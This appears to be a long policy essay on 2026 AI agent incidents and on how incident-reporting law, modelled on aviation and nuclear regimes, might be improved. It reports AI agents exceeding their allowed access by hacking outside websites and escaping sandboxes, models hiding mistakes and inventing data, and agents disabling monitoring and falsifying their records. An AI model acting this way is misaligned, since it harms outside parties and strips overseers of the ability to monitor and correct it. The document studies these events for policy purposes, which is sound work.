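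Journalists and independent researchers soon found activity outside those dates. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had said nothing about the wiki for weeks. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) says the agents made nearly 20,000 posts there, and cites researchers who think OpenAI knew by June. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers also found close to 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built.

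On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes during training and invented missing data. One unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. These cases look more like models deceiving their developer than the Hugging Face attack does. But a company could easily argue that a model hiding its errors in a training task did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

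OpenAI announced voluntary deadlines at the same time. It would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties would generally take longer, although OpenAI said it might publish an initial notice first. The public may therefore wait longest for full reports of incidents that affect outsiders.

Some experts distrust voluntary disclosure for another reason. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". A company that chooses what to disclose can favor failures that make its models look powerful over those that make its staff look careless. OpenAI's later disclosures include many that reflect badly on its staff, but they came after outsiders had started making their own discoveries.

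### What "tens of thousands" includes

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Unnamed sources provided the figure and said it could grow.

The count combines escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring, both in internal tests and in the real world. It includes failed attempts. Some episodes come from exercises much like red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that they can fix the problem. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the company.

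The total also depends on how much testing the companies do. A developer that tests twice as much will record about twice as many episodes with the same model, and Mills's sources say companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, though the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. California's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but that is a much narrower count and doesn't contradict the total.

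The episodes are still informative. In May, two months before the attack, METR published 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder. The companies had shared that information voluntarily. SB 53 would probably have required reports of few, if any, of the tens of thousands of episodes, because most caused no known harm and many happened in tests meant to provoke them.

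### Proposed repairs

The Institute for Law & AI recommends changing what triggers a report in California. Companies would report certain events whenever they happened, even if nobody was harmed:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changes to or theft of them;
- a model getting round its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

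Companies would also report near misses and anything else they judged important to public safety. They can observe the four listed events, so they would not have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe before reporting them.

OpenAI's team saw agents with forbidden internet access in late May. Under the institute's trigger and SB 53's 15-day deadline, California might have received a report by mid-June, about a month before the July attack. But the team would have had to recognise what it had seen and pass it on, which did not happen inside OpenAI. The institute would therefore also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

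If companies had to report every successful evasion of their controls separately, officials might receive thousands of reports about tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise reports, and that most events don't need urgent reports. Companies could sensibly file individual reports for events that reach anyone outside the company and periodic totals for the rest, including the number of test runs so that officials could work out a rate.

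The second group of repairs concerns internal use. A company that assesses its internal risks less thoroughly has less to put in the summaries it sends the state under SB 53. The institute proposes replacing those summaries with quarterly risk reports on set subjects, updated within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially above the last reported level. It would also apply incident reporting to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, however much computation they used. That would remove the doubt about OpenAI's internal model. Herbosch suggests that the EU cover unreleased models whose actions have a substantial effect there.

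Officials also need the power to ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive was incomplete, and a short report filed in July would have repeated it. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no authority to demand a second report or a technical investigation. The institute proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, direct a company to investigate particular questions, and bring in outside experts to examine the systems. Companies would have to keep the evidence for five years. METR has also proposed independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour.

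Without such powers, politicians have had to write letters. Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every escape and say whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. But a senator writing alone cannot compel an answer, and Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

The European AI Office is better placed, because since August it has been able to demand documents and fine companies. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 31 July. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office was investigating both companies in mid-October, and adds that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. If the Act does not cover models a company keeps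 to itself, the office may be unable to demand answers about the kind of model that did most of the hacking in July.

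## Did the 2026 disclosures change policy?

The warning-shot argument works only if officials act on the failures they see, and MIRI's team doubted that they would. OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face tested that doubt. Within four months, AI company staff, legislators and chief executives had called for ways to slow AI development, California had sued OpenAI and drafted much stricter rules, and federal agencies had issued guidance to developers on handling such incidents. But by late November California had not enacted its draft rules, and the federal guidance was voluntary.

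### July to September

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its main request was that the US government support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signers, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, although ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) treated the letter as a call to slow down.

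A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation into the break-in (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter urging businesses and governments to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled hacking (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

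Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, made a joint appeal to the leading companies on 4 September. They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and asked the companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them explaining that they did not mean the pact to replace government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

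About a week later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay selling shares to the public (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law by 16 November, but the order did not require companies to do anything. He asked how the state could require a "kill switch", a measure in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links this reversal to public alarm over the break-ins.

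### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and federal guidance

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He had subpoenaed the company by the start of October, and he sued it on 16 November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

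Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. He cited its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its finding a month later that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

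The White House responded quickly to an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model had been practising on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Days later it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

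The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have met this definition, without any argument about deception or the risk of catastrophe. The agencies also set up channels for reporting near misses. But companies are free to ignore the guidance, so in late 2026 the United States had a broad voluntary federal definition and a narrow mandatory one in California.

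### The November report

Newsom released his agencies' recommendations on 18 November. The state had consulted four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. Newsom had recently signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up parts of a system for outside checks. The recommendations are proposals, as the table shows.

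| Subject | California law in November 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write and follow their own frameworks (SB 53) | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Outside checks | A framework for independent verifiers (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reporting | Four kinds of critical safety incident (SB 53) | More kinds of incident |
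| Shutdown | No requirement | Companies develop verified shutdown protocols, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that designs its own successors | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use (SB 53) | The state can cap it, and companies disclose more about it |

The last row concerns what the state calls recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report and said that it included a ban on this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes only a power to cap it. Unlike a ban, that power would not restrict companies until an official used it.

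The shutdown proposal may be hard to carry out. When Newsom first asked for a kill switch, Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that one might not be technically feasible.

Newsom could have called a special session of the legislature to pass the recommendations before he left office in early January. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said on 23 November. Three days later legislative leaders still had not committed to a session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said trust in AI companies had to come from verification, "not pinky promises", and promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

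### How much did the incidents cause?

The lawsuit has the clearest link to the incidents. The attack prompted Bonta's investigation and is central to his case. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to users.

Newsom's reversal is harder to explain. Ambition alone does not account for it, because politicians already expected him to seek higher office when he vetoed SB 1047. He is now widely expected to run for president in 2028, and his announcements contrast California with a Trump administration that he accuses of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Public opinion had also changed since the veto. Under the warning-shot argument, elected officials act when voters are alarmed, so electoral motives are partly a way for incidents to affect policy.

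Other events also caused alarm. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues agreed. Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown only days before Newsom's order. The order came almost two months after OpenAI's admission, so these later events could have influenced it. They may have been partly a result of the break-ins, which gave people inside the industry a reason to speak out and the press a reason to cover what they said.

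The incidents also influenced some of the November proposals more than others. Newsom's order called for reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", a clear response to a break-in that state officials had decided SB 53 did not cover. The shutdown power revived an idea from 2024 that the break-ins made easier to defend. States were already moving toward outside checks. Illinois enacted yearly audits in early July, before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face knew of the attack, and a New York senator had introduced a verification bill in May. SB 813 and AB 1405 both date from early 2025, so the incidents did not produce these bills, though they may have made Newsom more willing to sign them.

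The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement has the weakest link to the disclosures. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a hacking test, not build a successor. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were more worried about recursive self-improvement than about break-ins. Willison describes their concern as intense competition combined with automated AI research speeding up progress. The July letter was also probably too large an undertaking to organise from nothing in a week, though the timing helped it attract attention.

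Another event suggests that the policy response depends on publicity as well as danger. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this result more concerning than OpenAI's failure. The worm did not prompt a comparable response, perhaps because it was a research demonstration with no corporate victim. It also used models that anyone can download, which a state can't control by supervising a few large companies.

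In Washington, the incidents led the administration to ask developers to report failures, but the president continued to reject a slowdown in AI development. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) blamed the incidents for damaging public trust in AI. The MPs listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in British regulation.

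The incidents therefore probably explain why California acted in the autumn of 2026 and why it wanted a wider definition of an incident. Much of the rest of the policy change came from people who had campaigned for years and had bills or proposals ready, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected.

### Carelessness, advertising or a warning

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed OpenAI's poor security practices. If he is right, the company ran a dangerous test badly, and other companies could avoid the same result by taking more care. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

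OpenAI's defence helps pessimists argue for limiting the whole industry, because if misbehaving agents are a problem for every developer, better management at OpenAI will not solve it. Bonta's accusation fits better with the moderate view that competent engineering and enforceable rules can control the risk. But his complaint also describes models that deceive the systems monitoring them, and that deception is harder to fix than a badly isolated test.

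Both explanations could be true, since the agents pursued a goal nobody gave them and OpenAI's staff missed early signals. Carelessness can expose a problem that more careful companies would also have but contain better.

Some sceptics, such as Konstantinos Gkoutzis, suspect that companies publicise dangerous failures to make their models look powerful. The August letter on cyber defence fits this theory, since several of the companies behind it sell AI that defenders might use. But the theory doesn't explain the less flattering disclosures. The visa applications made Anthropic's model look incompetent. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

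Companies' own interests could still have shaped the calls for a slowdown. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while a pact that binds everyone puts each company at much less of a disadvantage. Amodei and Altman had reason to want a pact whether or not the break-ins had frightened them, and executives of leading companies might also welcome rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. Their stated concern may still be sincere, but their calls are weak evidence of the incidents' effect.

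### Did anyone change their mind?

Kokotajlo and Ball both took the break-in seriously but fitted it into views they already held. Kokotajlo still wanted a slowdown, and Ball still wanted only narrow collective action.

Other moderates moved somewhat further. In November Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment treated the risks as documented, though they still saw an evidence dilemma. In July Bullock could not promise that everyone would agree on when regulation had become necessary. By November he was calling the state's report "excellent", including the part he understood as a ban on recursive self-improvement. He may have decided that the evidence now justified binding limits. But he had already supported rules that would take effect when a specified event occurred, so he may simply have thought it was time for them.

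Campaigners for stricter rules praised the proposals. Jay Shooster, who runs the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI, said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if they became law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the report took "the challenge of the moment seriously". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) includes both statements, but it was compiled from the governor's press releases, which include no critics.

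No prominent pessimist or moderate appears to have said that the events changed their estimate of how hard alignment is. The two groups moved closer on what governments should do, which is a smaller change. Newsom reversed his position most clearly, and he belongs to the audience that pessimists hoped to persuade. By 2026 he also had more of the evidence he had asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

MIRI's criteria for a warning shot help explain why the response was substantial but limited. The break-in was sudden, nobody disputed that AI had carried it out, and campaigners had policies ready. But it injured nobody, and much of the anger was about OpenAI's security practices, which a government can punish without restricting AI development.

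### What the laws contributed

Reporting laws produced little of the information that influenced officials. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned about the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own statements, and the companies that agents had breached. OpenAI's notice to the European AI Office was confidential.

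The laws may have had an indirect effect. A company that expects officials to ask questions has more reason to publish first, and OpenAI and Anthropic both made several of their disclosures while regulators were investigating. Reputation can have a similar effect without any law. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, while looking for answers. The two organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required it. Neely argues that each was more careful because it knew the other would publish. This works when an incident has a victim who notices it and is willing to speak.

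Confidential reporting does not help pessimists who want visible failures to persuade people. Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, the public would still have depended on Hugging Face for the news. A duty to publish serious incidents, or protection for staff who speak to journalists, would help these pessimists more. But officials would still need confidential reports about failures inside a company, such as a model deceiving its developer, because there is no outside victim to expose such failures.

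Moderates have incomplete evidence. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's case, other developers quickly identified similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. The lack of reports before July therefore did not show that their methods were safe. The known cases are still mostly those that affected outsiders or that companies chose to reveal, so nobody can use them to tell how common such failures are or whether they are becoming more frequent.

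Voluntary disclosure may also become less candid. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed, and when engineers knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. California's lawsuit has shown companies how a state can use their own reports against them. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. Since 16 November, the lawsuit has given them a new reason to publish less.

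## What can aviation and nuclear reporting teach?

Airlines and nuclear plant operators also know that reports of their mistakes can be used in court, yet they report thousands of their own errors, including many that hurt nobody. Both industries built much of this reporting after accidents that earlier warnings could have prevented.

### Aviation's separate channels

The United States has three separate bodies to investigate aviation accidents, punish rule-breaking and collect confidential reports. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, when someone dies or is seriously hurt or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* extends this duty to some events that may have harmed nobody, including a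 fire in flight, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, a landing on the wrong runway, and a collision-avoidance alert that the pilots had to obey to avert a substantial risk of a crash.

Operators must also preserve the wreckage, recordings and internal memoranda until the board takes or releases them. When the board lengthened its list of reportable incidents in 2010, it said it had already lost critical evidence because it was notified late of engine failures, according to Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010).

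The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules. The board identifies an accident's probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order a change. Federal law also bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Aviation's confidential reporting channel grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

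The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and in 1976 handed it to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or license pilots. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme.

### From a pilot's report to a corrected chart

In 2023 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) warned the FAA that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for aircraft to circle near a navigation beacon. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report leads to such a warning.

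A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant files a report online or by post. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has the authority to fix the problem, but it cannot order a fix. In the case of the charts, the FAA office responsible confirmed the discrepancy, told the control centre in Chicago and expected to have corrected charts by 5 October 2023.

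Analysts also choose reports for closer study and may call the sender to clarify details. NASA returns the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing and removes the identifying data from its records. It destroys the originals and puts anonymous versions of the studied reports in a public database.

The proof of filing matters because of a promise from the FAA. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, provided that:

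- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* attributes limited immunity of this kind to the NTSB, but it comes from the FAA. This matters for anyone copying the design, because only a body that can impose a penalty can waive it.

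NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports are therefore useful mainly in combination, as evidence of recurring problems such as fatigue or confusing procedures.

Counts of aviation incident reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to report and NASA does not verify the reports in its *ASRS Database Online*. When reports to a separate programme for charter operators fell in 2025, its organisers said compliance might have improved but cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip* (2025) considered falling participation more likely, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

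### Nuclear deadlines and the severity scale

Nuclear operators report directly to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets deadlines according to urgency, and *Licensee event report system* covers the written report that follows many events.

| Deadline | Examples of what an operator must report |
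|---|---|
| 1 hour | An emergency at the plant; an authorised departure from the plant's licensed operating limits |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that those limits require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor |
| 8 hours | Seriously degraded safety barriers; a condition that could have prevented the plant from shutting down safely or removing heat |
| 60 days | A written report on the event, its causes and the planned corrections |

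The eight-hour category covers a failure that "could have prevented" a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. During an event, operators must also immediately report plant behaviour "that is not understood", even before they have a diagnosis.

The written report must be clear to an expert who has never seen the plant. It covers the cause of each failure if known, the backup equipment available, the role of human error and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC can demand more information about an unusually complex or significant event.

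Nuclear reporting rules exempt some safety-system activations that were "part of a pre-planned sequence during testing". This exemption is narrower than SB 53's exemption for tests designed to elicit deception. The attack on Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's plan, so a rule worded like the nuclear one would not have exempted it from reporting.

The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) also amended the rules to reduce or eliminate reporting of events with little or no safety significance.

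Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, and Three Mile Island 5. An event that harmed nobody can still be rated, because one criterion is how far the plant's layers of protection failed. AI has no widely accepted scale like this. Such a scale could distinguish a harmless failed escape from an attack that got through several safeguards, which a count of "tens of thousands" of episodes does not. But countries rate their own events, and Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 and later 7.

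### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, so the reactor began losing coolant. The water level in one tank rose as the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the reactor had enough water and interfered with the emergency cooling. An editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Derivan, that day's shift supervisor, says the event started almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island.

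Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, neither told other plants what operators should do in such an event.

Several people had understood the danger. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memorandum that if the event had happened at full power, it would quite possibly have uncovered the reactor core. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analysed the problem and sent the results to the manufacturer and the NRC. These valves stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants before the Three Mile Island accident,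 and the manufacturer did not tell its customers.

On 28 March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A control-room light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that full cooling would have prevented the damage even with the valve open. It estimated the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion.

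The owner of Three Mile Island sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to pass on what had happened at Davis-Besse. Devanney writes in *TMI Lessons* that the court ruled against the owner because the NRC had listed the event in a routine monthly report to all plants. Other operators had received a notice, but it didn't explain what to do. If an AI law requires only a yearly anonymous summary, officials could comply fully and still leave other developers in much the same position.

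Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979 to inspect plants and set standards above the legal minimum. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. NRC chair Ho Nieh told the outlet that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", though Nieh had recently worked at INPO on loan from a utility. The US has had no comparable accident since 1979, but stricter regulation may be part of the reason.

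Utilities have a financial reason to accept the scrutiny. US law makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* notes that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining.

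### Four design rules

Aviation and nuclear power both collect reports of near misses. Crashes and damaged cores are rare, so operators that reported only disasters would have almost nothing to learn from. A list of observable events that must be reported, such as a landing on the wrong runway, also leaves a company less room to argue that the danger was too small to matter.

Aviation and nuclear power also separate learning from punishment, though to different degrees. Aviation uses separate bodies for the two and protects the individual reporter. In nuclear power, the NRC both receives reports and enforces the rules, but INPO gives plants a second channel in which their peers judge them.

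Both industries employ people who can interpret the reports they receive. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Early in the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms sounded, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Unsorted incident reports could overwhelm an official in the same way. The tens of thousands of AI episodes that companies were reviewing in September 2026 would amount to only a few months of reports for ASRS, although the record of an agent's actions can be far longer than a pilot's form.

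Finally, somebody has to send the findings back quickly to the people who can use them, in a form they can act on. United warned only its own pilots after the 1974 near miss, and the warnings about Davis-Besse never left the manufacturer and the NRC.

### The incentive not to look

A company can only report incidents it has found, so penalizing it for what it reports also discourages it from looking. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agents have escaped a test environment unnoticed. A thorough search would cost $200,000. If the search found an escape, the developer would have to report it, and it expects the resulting fines, lawsuits and lost business to cost $10 million. If it doesn't search and an escape did happen, there is a 10% chance that an outsider will discover it, which would cost the developer $30 million because it would look negligent. Searching therefore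 has an expected cost of about $2.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for not searching.

Searching has an expected cost of $2.2 million ($200,000 plus 20% of $10 million). Not searching has an expected cost of $600,000 (20% × 10% × $30 million). The company saves money by not looking, even though being caught costs three times as much as reporting. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the value of fixing a fault before it does more damage, which could be large.

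Raising the penalty for a reported escape would make this worse. Cutting the cost of a reported escape to $1 million would lower the expected cost of searching to $400,000, and the company would search. Audits and whistleblowers could also raise the chance of outside discovery to 40%, which would bring the expected cost of not searching to $2.4 million. The FAA's promise combines both approaches, since immunity is worth much more to a pilot who thinks a controller or another crew may have seen the mistake than to one whom nobody saw.

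Legislators can also punish companies for not looking for problems. Nuclear licences require operators to test safety equipment on a schedule. If an operator misses a test and then finds that the equipment was not working, the exemption for late tests does not apply. SB 53 comes closest to this by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, including their procedures for identifying incidents. However, each company decides how thorough those procedures are.

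Mandatory inspections don't remove the incentive either. In late 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant, to check its reactor for cracks by the end of the year. The owner persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until February. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole in its steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner later accepted $28 million in penalties over false statements to the NRC.

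### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's system failed badly in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. On 28 October 2018 the sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but their maintenance log left out the most important symptoms. The next crew flew the same aircraft the following morning and met the same fault, and all 189 people on board died. As with the 1974 near miss, the warning had not reached the next crew.

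After the crash, several American pilots filed ASRS reports about the aircraft. One called its manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Not all of these reports concerned the faulty software, so they were weaker warnings than they later appeared. The FAA had stronger evidence from its own analysts, who estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. It grounded the model only after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

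Better incident reporting might have saved the Lion Air flight, but it could not have made the FAA act sooner on an estimate it already had. It also could not have fully made up for Boeing employees withholding information about the software, before the aircraft entered service, from the officials who assessed pilot training. The FAA had relied on Boeing to describe its own product, as AI regulators rely on AI companies.

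### Where AI differs

AI companies would be much harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers, so an alert that described an unusual model or testing method would probably identify the company. NASA's approach would work better for individual employees, who number in the thousands. An engineer could report a careless test to a neutral body that concealed the engineer's name, even if everyone guessed the employer.

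Regulators also have less to offer AI developers in return for reports. Pilots file partly to avoid losing their licences, but AI developers don't have licences. A state could instead promise not to use a company's incident reports against it, much as federal law protects the NTSB's reports. This would encourage candour, but it could have excluded some evidence from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which drew on the company's own publications. A protection as narrow as the FAA's, covering only prompt reports of inadvertent failures, would exclude less evidence.

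The causes of AI incidents are harder to establish, since a developer may know only that retraining made a behaviour rarer. The developer then has less to teach other companies, but it still has reason to report. The nuclear rule on reporting behaviour that operators don't understand is a model for such a duty.

Like AI developers today, the airlines of 1974 and the reactor manufacturer of 1977 kept warnings from their rivals. A developer can describe how an agent got out of a sandbox without revealing how it trained the model. Other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own once OpenAI's became public, so they can clearly use the information. But unlike reactor owners, they don't share the cost of accidents.

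The hardest difference is that an AI system, unlike a stuck valve, may interfere with the evidence. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records. Developers would need to keep logs where the model cannot change them, much as aircraft carry protected flight recorders. The NRC did not require a detailed data recorder at Three Mile Island, and the plant had one only because the manufacturer had installed it temporarily and never removed it.

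### How the AI laws measure up

| Design rule | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | Only certain deception of the developer | Same, but its new office may be able to require more | Same as California | Unclear |
| Separate learning from punishment | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general sues | A regulator receives reports | Attorney general is one of the recipients | The Commission receives reports and can fine |
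| Employ analysts | Office reviews reports but cannot demand more | Dedicated office, paid for by developers | No dedicated office; yearly outside audits from 2028 | AI Office; the Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Send findings back | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 | Yearly report from 2029 | Individual reports are confidential |

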